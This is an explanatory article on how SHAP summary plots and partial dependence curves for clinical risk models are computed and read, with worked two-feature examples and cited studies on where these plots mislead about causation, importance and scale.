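# SHAP summary plots and partial dependence for clinical risk models: how they work and where they mislead

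## Clinical risk models and what a global explanation is asked to show

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate their chance of an outcome such as death in intensive care, sepsis or kidney disease. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a condition is already present, and prognostic models estimate the chance that it will occur later. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for such models, describes their main purpose as supporting clinical decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for more tests or start a treatment. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year.

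Many recent models are too complex to understand by inspection, so their developers publish plots meant to show what drives the predictions. Two common kinds are the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) summary plot, which shows how far each input moved each patient's prediction up or down, and the partial dependence curve, which shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. Both describe the model, but readers can easily mistake them for descriptions of the disease.

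### From patients' records to a prediction

Each input to the model is called a feature, though medical authors often call it a "predictor". The output is the prediction, usually a probability. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent model. It estimates the probability of kidney injury after an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries with injected dye, using eight features that include age, serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and whether the patient takes a certain kind of blood pressure drug.

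An algorithm builds such a model from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, in this case 2,677 people at a hospital in Dali, China, of whom 302 had the injury. It adjusts the model until the predictions are as close as possible to those outcomes. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe how this works for decision trees. A tree splits the patients into two groups by one feature, such as whether creatinine is above a certain level, and then splits each group again. Everyone who ends up in the same final group, or leaf, gets the same prediction. At each split, the algorithm searches all the features and cut-offs for the pair that brings predictions closest to the recorded outcomes.

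One small tree is easy to read but often predicts poorly, so gradient boosting combines many. It fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, scales that tree down, and adds it to the model. XGBoost, the method in Zhao and colleagues' title, is a popular variant.

Nobody can read a boosted tree ensemble or a neural network the way a doctor reads a points score. SOFA, a score that intensive care doctors use to grade organ failure, gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems and adds them up, so anyone can see what a bad kidney result contributes. A boosted ensemble doesn't list each feature's contribution this way. The model in *Development and validation of a cardiometabolic multimorbidity prediction model* is fairly small, with nine features and 199 trees that each check a patient against at most two cut-offs, but it can still contain up to 597 cut-offs and 796 leaf values.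 Blood pressure may appear in dozens of those trees, at different cut-offs and alongside different features, and the effect of a higher reading on the prediction depends on all of them together. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so no single weight gives the effect of age on risk.

There is no sharp line between readable and unreadable models, though. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, point out that even logistic regression, the traditional model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, becomes unreadable once it has hundreds of features and many interactions.

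Boosted models for a yes-or-no outcome usually add up their trees in log-odds, then convert the total into a probability. The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises that risk to about 40%. For a patient who starts at a risk of 2% (log-odds −3.89), the same addition raises the risk to only about 5.3%. SHAP plots can use either scale, so the axis label matters. On a log-odds axis, the change in percentage points that a shift of 1 represents depends on the patient's starting risk.

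### How well a model predicts, and what that leaves open

Researchers judge a risk model first on discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who have the event from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Across all possible pairs of one patient with the event and one without, the AUROC is the share in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted probability (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). A value of 0.5 means no ability to discriminate, and 1 means perfect ranking.

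The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be excellent even when the predicted probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian tumours with an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even women at extremely high risk of cancer would then be advised against advanced surgery. A model therefore also needs calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed risks. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 in every 100 should go on to have the event.

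Zhao and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.876 in Dali and 0.819 at a second hospital, in Baoshan. Its calibration slope in Baoshan was 0.747, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. Consistent with this, the model underestimated the risk of lower-risk patients. A plain logistic regression on the same eight features performed nearly as well as their model.

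None of these numbers shows which features produced the predictions, and a model can score well for reasons that would alarm its users. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe two well-known cases. A model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on marks specific to the hospital that took the image. Another model assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of complications because such patients typically received aggressive care. The second case is more awkward because the pattern in the records was real. The danger was that a hospital might act on it, for example by treating asthma patients less urgently.

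### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns one patient's prediction. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10%, one patient's is 15%, and SHAP divides the difference into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. A global explanation summarises how the model uses its features across many patients. The summary plot ranks the features by importance, while partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes over the range of one feature.

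How often researchers publish such explanations depends on the field. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care and found some form of explanation in 64. For chronic kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports explanations in only 16 of 169 studies. Some studies include both plots even when the model hardly needs them. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an explainable machine learning model*, used SHAP and partial dependence to interpret a ten-feature logistic regression for advanced diabetic kidney disease, although its coefficients could be read directly.

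### Three claims in one sentence

Kresnowati, Suhartono and colleagues (2026) used the insurance records of 7,581 Indonesian patients with type 2 diabetes, 864 of whom developed chronic kidney disease, in *Web-based Machine Learning Model for Predicting Chronic Kidney Disease*. In the SHAP summary plot of their best model (AUROC 0.847), the use of rapid-acting insulin was among the most influential features. A reader might sum this up as "insulin is a top driver", which could mean that the model relies heavily on insulin use, that insulin use is associated with kidney disease in the data, or that insulin use helps cause the disease. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

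The model claim is that the output changes with the insulin entry. We can test this without outcome data by switching the entry from "no" to "yes" in some inputs, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the fitted model's predictions before and after. The claim could be true even of a bad model, such as one trained on shuffled outcomes.

The association claim is that, in the population the records come from, patients who take insulin develop kidney disease more often than those who do not. Supporting it requires comparing recorded outcomes in the two groups, with enough patients in each, and stating clearly whether the comparison holds other features equal, because an association can shrink or reverse once it does. A simple comparison of this kind needs no model, and a model's behaviour is an unsafe substitute for it. The cardiometabolic model with 199 trees had an AUROC of 0.820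 on its training patients and 0.694 on others. Its developers attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that some of what the trees had captured was peculiar to the training set. Conversely, a feature strongly associated with the outcome may hardly change the predictions if another feature carries the same information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) treats it as a common misinterpretation to infer statistical or causal relationships in the world from interventional SHAP, one of the main versions of the method.

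The causal claim is that insulin itself raises the risk, so withholding it would lower the risk. Carriero and colleagues name randomised experiments as the accepted gold standard for such claims. Where randomisation is impossible or unethical, researchers can use causal inference from ordinary records, which depends on further assumptions about what else differs between treated and untreated patients. Those assumptions typically hold for at most one feature in a model, usually the treatment under study. A sound causal estimate for that feature therefore does not justify reading the other rows of a summary plot causally.

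Kresnowati and colleagues cite trial evidence against the causal claim about insulin. In a large British trial, intensive glucose-lowering treatment, including insulin, slowed the progression of an early sign of kidney damage. They conclude that their own finding presumably reflects confounding by indication, because doctors prescribe rapid-acting insulin to people with long-standing or poorly controlled diabetes, which itself harms the kidneys. Yet their closing section lists rapid-acting insulin among the "clinically significant risk factors" that the model identified. The term "risk factor" can mislead here, because some readers take it to mean anything associated with a disease and others take it to mean a cause.

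### Describing, predicting and explaining

An older distinction from statistics underlies this division. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguished three purposes of statistical modelling. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of the data compactly, predictive modelling aims at accurate predictions for new observations, and explanatory modelling tests causal hypotheses. The same regression can serve any of these purposes, but the regression function represents a supposed causal mechanism in explanatory work and an association in predictive work.

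Shmueli also showed why success at prediction is weak evidence of a correct mechanism. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + variance

Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance comes from estimating it on a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain a disease mainly try to remove bias, while those who want to predict it try to minimize the sum of squared bias and variance. A model with a somewhat wrong form can therefore predict better than the correct one if it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias. This means a high AUROC does not show that the features act on the disease in the way the model's shape suggests.

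Carriero and colleagues apply Shmueli's scheme to SHAP and similar methods and conclude that what computer scientists call an "explanation" of a prediction model is, in Shmueli's terms, a description. They illustrate this with a simulated kidney disease model in which insulin ranks first although it does the kidneys no harm. They also hold that a description of how a model works is "by extension" a description of the data behind it. That inference is safe only to the extent that the model has captured the data well and the plot represents the model accurately, and they warn that methods such as SHAP can lose interactions and other complex patterns. Claims about the model and claims about associations in the data therefore need separate evidence, even though Shmueli's "describing" could cover both.

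### What people use the plots for

Finding errors in a model is the least demanding use of a global explanation, because the explanation only has to be accurate about the model, not the underlying biology. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease* reports SHAP analysis as a check for leakage, in which traces of the final diagnosis get into the inputs. A model with this fault performs very well in testing but fails in clinical use, when the diagnosis has not yet been made. If a feature that could only have come from the diagnosis ranks at the top of the plot, the developers know which input to investigate.

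It is hard to judge a model's plausibility from its explanation plots. *Early mortality risk prediction in critically ill patients with liver cancer* describes its SHAP ranking as clinically interpretable and broadly consistent with the baseline differences between patients and with a conventional survival regression. Since those comparisons used the same study's patients, the agreement suggests that the model reflects its data but is little evidence that the data reflect the disease. Carriero and colleagues think these plots are a poor basis for judging plausibility, because a good prediction model may contain correlations that run opposite to the causal direction. Kresnowati and colleagues found a similar pattern. Chronic heart disease and disease of the dental pulp both appeared to protect the kidneys, probably because people who see doctors and dentists regularly get better care. An odd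 row like this is a good reason to check the records, but it is not enough on its own to reject the model.

Researchers also use the plots to suggest risk factors for further study. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, describes its SHAP findings as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory of biological mechanisms". This limit is reasonable if someone then checks the association in other patients and uses other methods to test whether it is causal.

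The causal claim becomes unavoidable when clinicians advise patients, because a patient who hears what drives a risk will want to know what to change. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a birth, but still recommends the explanations for individual counselling. The two positions are compatible as long as the counselling covers only why the estimate is high or low. Zheng and colleagues went further and built an online calculator that clinicians and patients can use directly, which returns the important features along with the risk. Such output can easily turn into advice, as in a sample statement that *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports showing to ten clinicians next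 to SHAP plots: "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." A prediction model can establish that its own output would fall by that much if someone entered the lower figure, but it would take a trial of cholesterol treatment to establish whether the patient's risk would fall too.

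## How SHAP values are computed and how the summary plot is read

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. The rule for dividing that difference comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups split what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953, and Hart (2008, *Shapley Value*) calls it a central concept of the field. Shapley (1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*) described it as measuring a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A coalition is any subset of the players, and a player's marginal worth is what the coalition gains when that player joins.

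### The Shapley formula

Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, illustrate Shapley's rule with three drugs. Drug A alone produces a response in 40% of patients, B in 50% and C in 60%. A and B together reach 70%, A and C 65%, B and C 80%, and all three 90%. A's contribution to the 90% depends on when it is added. It contributes 40 points by itself, 20 on top of B, 5 on top of C, and 10 on top of both. Shapley's rule averages A's contribution over every order in which the drugs could be added. A is first in two of the six orders, just after B in one, just after C in one, and last in two, so its value is (2 × 40 + 20 + 5 + 2 × 10) / 6 = 20.8 points. B's value is 33.3 and C's is 35.8, so the three sum to 90 apart from rounding.

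For any game with M players, the value of player j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out j, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of players in S. v(S) is the payoff to S alone, so the last bracket is the amount j adds to it. Of the M! orders in which the players can join, the fraction is the share in which exactly the members of S come before j.

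In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. The coalition S is a set of features whose values we know, and v(S) is the prediction we would expect from the model if we knew only those values. To estimate v(S), software typically keeps the patient's values for the features in S, fills in the rest from the background data, runs the model on each filled-in record and averages the results. Conditional SHAP takes into account how the filled-in features correlate with the known ones, while interventional SHAP ignores this correlation.

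Shapley proved that only his formula has all four of these properties. The values add up to the payout, so a patient's SHAP values sum to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction (efficiency, also called local accuracy). A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero (the null player property). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value (symmetry). If a game is the sum of smaller games, each player's value is the sum of their values in the smaller games (additivity), which is useful for boosted trees because the model is a sum of trees.

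The null player property guarantees a SHAP value of zero only for a feature that never changes v. With interventional SHAP, this covers every feature the model ignores, but with conditional SHAP, an ignored feature can still get a nonzero SHAP value through its correlation with other features.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, stressed a further property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, regardless of the other features, that feature's value must not fall. Some older importance measures for trees lack this property, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed with two small models in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. One model predicts a risk score of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The other also adds 10 for anyone with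 a cough, so cough matters more than fever. In this second model, fever ranks above cough both by a simple count of splits and by "gain", a standard measure that totals the reduction in training error from each feature's splits, whereas cough ranks first by the average size of the SHAP values.

SHAP values are not the only reasonable explanation of a prediction, because Shapley's formula gives a unique answer only after the analyst has defined v(S). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this definition as often the most consequential modelling choice. Two analysts who define v(S) differently can apply the formula correctly to the same model and patient and still get different values.

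### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model has only two features, age over 70 and high blood pressure. Half of patients are over 70 and half have high blood pressure, independently of each other. The model predicts a risk of 10% for patients with neither, 20% for those with one and 40% for those with both. The average prediction is (10 + 20 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 22.5%, which is our best guess for a patient we know nothing about.

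For a patient with both, if we learn the age first, blood pressure is still equally likely to be high or normal, so the expected prediction rises by 7.5 points to (40 + 20) / 2 = 30%. If we already know that blood pressure is high, the expected prediction starts at 30%, and learning the age raises it by 10 points to 40%. These are the only two orders, so the SHAP value of age is their average, (7.5 + 10) / 2 = 8.75 points. Blood pressure has the same value by symmetry, and the two add up to the 17.5 points between 22.5% and 40%.

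For a patient who is over 70 but has normal blood pressure, learning the age first again adds 7.5 points. Learning first that blood pressure is normal lowers the expected prediction to (10 + 20) / 2 = 15%, and learning the age then raises it by 5 points to 20%. The SHAP value of age is the average of 7.5 and 5, or +6.25. Normal blood pressure lowers the prediction by 7.5 points if we learn it first and by 10 if we learn it second, so its SHAP value is −8.75. The two values sum to −2.5, which is the difference between this patient's prediction of 20% and the average of 22.5%.

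| Patient | Prediction | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of blood pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70, high blood pressure | 40% | +8.75 | +8.75 | +17.5 |
| Over 70, normal blood pressure | 20% | +6.25 | −8.75 | −2.5 |
| 70 or under, high blood pressure | 20% | −8.75 | +6.25 | −2.5 |
| 70 or under, normal blood pressure | 10% | −6.25 | −6.25 | −12.5 |

Normal findings also get SHAP values, sometimes large ones. This may seem odd to clinicians used to points scores, where a normal result usually scores 0. SHAP values are measured relative to the average patient, and a normal blood pressure lowers the predicted risk relative to that average.

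Readers can also easily mistake a SHAP value for the effect of changing a feature. Setting the age entry of the patient with both features to 70 or under would lower the prediction by 20 points, from 40% to 20%, which is more than twice the SHAP value of 8.75. The SHAP value is smaller because it compares the patient with a population in which half the people are over 70, and because it splits the extra risk from having both features between the two.

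The comparison population matters just as much. Suppose the background data came from a geriatric ward where everyone is over 70 and half have high blood pressure. The average prediction would be 30%, and the patient with both features would get 0 for age and +10 for blood pressure. The model and the patient are the same as before, but age gets 0 because it no longer distinguishes this patient from the comparison group.

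### From Shapley's formula to TreeSHAP

The two-feature example has four coalitions. A model with nine features has 512, and one with 79 features has about 6 × 10²³, far too many to evaluate one by one. Much of the development of SHAP has been about finding ways to avoid evaluating them all.

One early approach, Shapley regression values, trained a separate model on every subset of features. This meant features were actually left out of training, but it required many models. Other approaches kept a single model and used sampling. The sampling method that Lundberg and Lee describe replaces unknown features with values from the training data, so the model doesn't need retraining. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing Shapley values to machine learning in 2010.

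In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, all have the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. Within that class, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, consistency and missingness, a condition under which a feature marked as absent gets no credit. They named these values SHAP and proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates all of a patient's values together by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's output over many coalitions. Kernel SHAP works with any model, but it has to run the model many times for each patient. Its estimates also vary somewhat between runs when it samples the coalitions.

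SHAP values for a linear model can be calculated directly from its coefficients if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee show that each value is then the feature's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the mean. On the log-odds scale, a summary plot of a logistic regression therefore adds little to the coefficients beyond showing how the feature values are distributed.

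TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, computes SHAP values quickly for decision trees and for sums of trees such as XGBoost models. It estimates v(S) for a single coalition by walking down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch; at any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. Repeating this for every coalition would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP makes one pass through the tree and tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf, which is enough to apply the Shapley weights.

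With T trees, at most L leaves per tree, M features and a maximum depth of D, the direct method takes time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, while TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T × L × D², so each added feature no longer doubles the running time. In the 2018 paper, TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce similarly precise values for one kidney disease dataset with 10,745 clinic visits.

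The values are exact in that they contain no sampling error, but they still depend on how the algorithm defines v(S), and the walk down the tree is only one way to define it. The 2019 paper adds a version that fills in unknown features from explicit background data, independently of the known features. This version is slower because it repeats the work for each background patient (the paper's experiments used 200), but it can also explain a transformed output, such as a probability instead of log-odds.

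### Building the plot

The summary plot requires a SHAP value for every feature of every patient, so computation speed matters. A dataset of 14,407 people and 79 features requires more than 1.1 million values.

If the two-feature example has 400 patients, 100 of each kind, the summary plot has one row for age and one for blood pressure, with one dot per patient in each row. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature value, by convention red for high and blue for low. The age row has 100 red dots at +8.75, 100 red dots at +6.25, 100 blue dots at −6.25 and 100 blue dots at −8.75. Dots at the same position stack vertically, so the row is thicker where there are more patients.

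The rows are ordered by mean absolute SHAP value, the average distance of the dots from zero. For age this is (8.75 + 6.25 + 8.75 + 6.25) / 4 = 7.5 points, and blood pressure ties with it. An ordinary average would be useless here because, as *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) points out, the positive and negative values cancel to zero. A bar chart of the mean absolute values often accompanies the summary plot. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, uses a common layout, with the bar chart, the summary plot and a set of SHAP dependence plots side by side.

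In the age row, all the red dots are to the right of zero and all the blue dots to the left, so the model generally gives older patients higher predictions. The gap between +6.25 and +8.75 among the red dots comes from the interaction with blood pressure. Rows from real data are harder to read. For a feature with a U-shaped effect, such as body mass index in some mortality models, both red and blue dots can appear on the right, with purple dots for middling values on the left. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues warn that the shape of a relationship is hard to read from colour alone and suggest a dependence plot for that. Colour can also mislead for categories, because which category counts as "high" depends on the coding. If men are coded as 1 and women as 2, the dots for women are red.

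### A rare but large effect in the NHANES I model

The best-known summary plot of a medical model comes from the 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues. They used NHANES I, a survey that examined a cross-section of the US population between 1971 and 1974, and follow-up records to 1992. Removing people without follow-up data or common measurements left 14,407, of whom 4,785 had a recorded death. They trained an XGBoost model on 79 features to predict the risk of death over time. The model outputs the logarithm of a hazard ratio, a measure of how fast people die relative to others, so the plot's horizontal axis is in units of log hazard ratio, not percentage points.

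Age ranks first by a wide margin. Sex is next, with SHAP values about 0.6 higher for men than for women, which corresponds to a hazard about 1.8 times as high. According to the paper, this is roughly equivalent to being seven years older. The dots for each sex are spread out because the effect of sex in the model depends on other features.

Blood protein, further down the plot, has a small mean absolute SHAP value, and most readers would overlook it on a bar chart. But its row on the summary plot has a long tail of red dots to the right, representing a few people whose high blood protein greatly raised their predicted risk. Many other laboratory measurements show similar tails, always on the right. Lundberg and colleagues attribute this to there being many ways to die abnormally early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live abnormally long.

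That interpretation is plausible, but it goes beyond what the plot shows. The tail shows that the model strongly raises its prediction for a few people, so it had few examples from which to learn how large the increase should be. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports a similar pattern in a logistic regression on hospital data. Creatinine ranked only 14th of 21 features, but high levels could have a strong effect on the prediction. The paper notes that the statistical significance of this effect is unknown. Outcome records are needed to check whether people with very high blood protein really died sooner.

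### How common an effect is and how large it is

Blood protein ranks low because the mean absolute SHAP value depends on both the size of an effect and the number of people it affects. To illustrate, we can add two features to the earlier example, each independent of everything else. One is a rare condition that 1% of patients have and that adds 30 percentage points to the predicted risk. Patients with the condition get a SHAP value of +29.7 and everyone else gets −0.3, so the mean absolute value is 0.01 × 29.7 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.594. The other feature is present in half of patients and adds 1.2 points. Its SHAP values are +0.6 and −0.6, so its mean absolute value is 0.6.

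The feature worth 1.2 points therefore ranks above the condition worth 30. That order may be right for planning a whole hospital's workload, but it is badly wrong for a doctor whose patient has the rare condition. The dots show the difference if the plot includes the condition's row. Many published plots show only the top 10 or 20 features, and this cut-off tends to remove rare but dangerous findings.

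### Log-odds or probability

The ranking can also change with the scale of the output. Suppose one feature acts mainly in low-risk patients, where it raises the risk from 1% to 4%, and another acts mainly in high-risk patients, where it raises the risk from 40% to 55%. In probability, the increases are 3 and 15 percentage points, so the second feature looks five times as important. In log-odds, they are 1.42 and 0.61, so the first looks more important. If both features affect the same number of patients, their rows in the summary plot can swap places even though the model is the same.

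*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows this with two summary plots of one model that order the features differently. Sometimes the choice of scale makes little difference. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues compared both scales for a model that classifies breast tumours, and the same three features ranked highest on each, although the top feature's mean absolute SHAP value was 0.26 in probability and 3.81 in log-odds.

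The scale also affects the individual dots. In a model that is linear in log-odds, a feature's SHAP value on that scale depends only on the feature's own value. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that on the probability scale it depends on all the other features too. Ten patients with the same blood pressure would therefore share one position on a log-odds plot but could have ten different positions on a probability plot. The starting point also changes with the scale. In the two-feature example, the average log-odds is −1.34, which corresponds to a risk of 20.7%, while the average risk is 22.5%.

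Probability and log-odds are both valid scales for SHAP values. Probability is easier to discuss with patients and closer to clinical decisions, but TreeSHAP is fastest on log-odds for most boosted models.

### Splitting and merging columns

Each row on the plot corresponds to a column in the data, and the number of columns depends partly on how the data were prepared. Analysts often turn a category into several yes-or-no columns, one per level, which is called one-hot encoding. Smoking status can become one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". If a linear model splits its weight equally between the two, each gets half the mean absolute SHAP value that a single column would have had. A feature with a value of 6 points then appears as two rows of 3 points each, both ranked below a feature with 4.

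When a categorical feature is split into several columns, summing their SHAP values recovers the feature's value in a linear model but not in general, because each extra column is an extra player and changes the game used to compute every feature's value. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) notes that the value of a group of columns usually differs from the sum of their separate values. *groupShapley* (2021) offers a cleaner solution by treating all the columns of one categorical feature as a single player. Clinical work often uses less principled methods. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* describes both summing and averaging the columns' importance. Averaging puts features with many levels at a disadvantage. If four columns have an importance of 1 each, the feature scores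 4 by summing and 1 by averaging.

Merging a feature's values can also change its apparent importance. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied models of income and health insurance built from US census data. They grouped age into bands, retrained the model and compared where age ranked among each person's SHAP values before and after. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such merging to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature.

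Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that the rankings changed much less. Patel trained a model on another census dataset, froze it, and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. In every test, the SHAP value of age changed by more than the random variation of Kernel SHAP, but the order of the features hardly changed. The median rank correlation was above 0.979, where 1 means an identical order.

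The two results differ partly because Hwang and colleagues report the extreme cases, while Patel reports the typical one. Hwang's income data had only eight features, so a move of 20 places was possible only because the study ranked one-hot columns separately. Patel kept each categorical feature as a single column. Retraining probably matters too, since a new model can rely less on age and more on another feature. Neither study used medical data, but clinical datasets involve the same kinds of choices, such as whether to record kidney function as a number or as a disease stage.

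### Movement in the output and gain in accuracy

SHAP values are calculated from the model and the features, without using the recorded outcomes, such as which patients died. A feature high on the summary plot therefore changes the predictions a lot, but may not improve them. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* makes the same point and proposes a related method, XPER, which divides a measure of performance, rather than the prediction, among the features.

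Permutation importance, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, is a simpler way to measure a feature's contribution to accuracy. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation experiments, describes the steps. The analyst measures the model's error on data not used to train it, then shuffles only one feature's values among the records, which breaks the link between that feature and the outcome. The resulting increase in error is the feature's importance. Because each shuffle is random, the study repeated the process 30 times per feature.

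The two-feature model shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose its predictions are right for every combination of features, so that, for example, 40% of patients with both features have the event. Shuffling age then raises the expected squared error from 0.1625 to 0.175, so age correctly receives a positive permutation importance. Now suppose the model has overfitted and age is irrelevant, so that the true risk is 15% with normal blood pressure and 30% with high blood pressure at any age. The SHAP values are the same as before, and age still has a mean absolute value of 7.5 points, but its permutation importance is zero because shuffling age no longer increases the expected error.

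Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, in *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, compared the two methods on real records. Their model used 50 features to predict which of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over would die within 90 days of visiting their general practitioner. Both methods ranked the same two diagnoses first and second, but in opposite order, and their rankings differed more below that. Recent use of goserelin, a hormone drug for cancer, ranked 4th by SHAP and 27th by permutation. Temozolomide, a drug for brain tumours, ranked 4th by permutation and 11th by SHAP.

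Some of that disagreement may come from how the rankings were computed. The SHAP ranking used a random sample of 1,000 patients, which would include very few users of either drug. The permutation scores were based on accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly. Only 1.9% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everybody would be right about 98% of the time, and shuffling a useful feature might barely lower accuracy. A measure such as the AUROC or the squared error of the predicted probabilities would have been more sensitive.

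Permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, and the features' scores don't add up to the model's performance. When features are correlated, shuffling can also create combinations of values that no real patient could have, a problem it shares with interventional SHAP. Still, a developer who wants to drop a costly blood test from a model can use permutation importance to estimate roughly how much accuracy would be lost. Retraining the model without the test gives a better estimate.

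## How partial dependence curves are computed and read

A partial dependence curve plots a model's average prediction, on the vertical axis, against the value of one feature, on the horizontal axis. It shows where along the feature's range the prediction changes, whereas the colours in a SHAP summary plot show only roughly whether high values of the feature raise the prediction. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the curve alongside gradient boosting as a way to see what a boosted model had learned, but the curve can be computed for any model that returns a prediction.

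### The definition and the algorithm

Call the model f, the value of the chosen feature x, and a patient's other features z. Partial dependence at x is

PD(x) = E[ f(x, z) ]

The average runs over the other features as they occur in the whole population, not only among patients whose own value is x. With n patients, the estimate is

PD(x) ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(x, zᵢ)

where zᵢ stands for the other features of patient i.

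To draw the curve for age, an analyst chooses a grid of values, such as every fifth year from 40 to 80. The analyst then enters 40 as every patient's age, leaves their other features as they are, runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions. That average is the height of the curve at 40. Repeating this for 45, 50 and so on gives the remaining points, which software usually joins with lines. A categorical feature such as sex gets one bar per category instead of a curve. The procedure needs the fitted model and the patients' features, but not their outcomes.

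In the two-feature model, half of the patients have high blood pressure. If we set everyone's age to 70 or under, half get a prediction of 10% and half get 20%, so the average is 15%. If we set everyone's age to over 70, half get 20% and half get 40%, so the average is 30%. The partial dependence for age therefore rises from 15% to 30%.

| Age entry | Partial dependence | Difference from the 22.5% average | SHAP values of age | Their mean |
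|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or under | 15% | −7.5 | −8.75 and −6.25 | −7.5 |
| Over 70 | 30% | +7.5 | +6.25 and +8.75 | +7.5 |

The third and fifth columns agree because age and blood pressure are independent here. When features are independent, a feature's mean SHAP value among patients with a given value of that feature always equals the partial dependence at that value minus the average prediction. The SHAP values also show how much age's contribution varies between patients, while the curve shows only an average.

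### What the curve measures

The curve shows how the average prediction would change if we altered only this feature in every record. This differs from comparing the predictions for patients who are actually over 70 with those for younger patients. Suppose 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones have high blood pressure. The average prediction is then 36% for the older patients and 12% for the younger ones, a gap of 24 points. The partial dependence still rises by 15 points, from 15% to 30%, because it averages over all patients, half of whom have high blood pressure, as before.

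Friedman considered plotting the first kind of comparison but preferred partial dependence, because the comparison also includes the effects of other features associated with the chosen one. For a claim about how the model uses age, 15 points is the relevant figure. A drawback of partial dependence is that some of the altered records may describe implausible patients.

### ICE curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting each patient's curve before averaging the curves. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows f(x, zᵢ) for one patient as x varies, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. Friedman had already suggested drawing such curves for a few randomly chosen records as a spot check.

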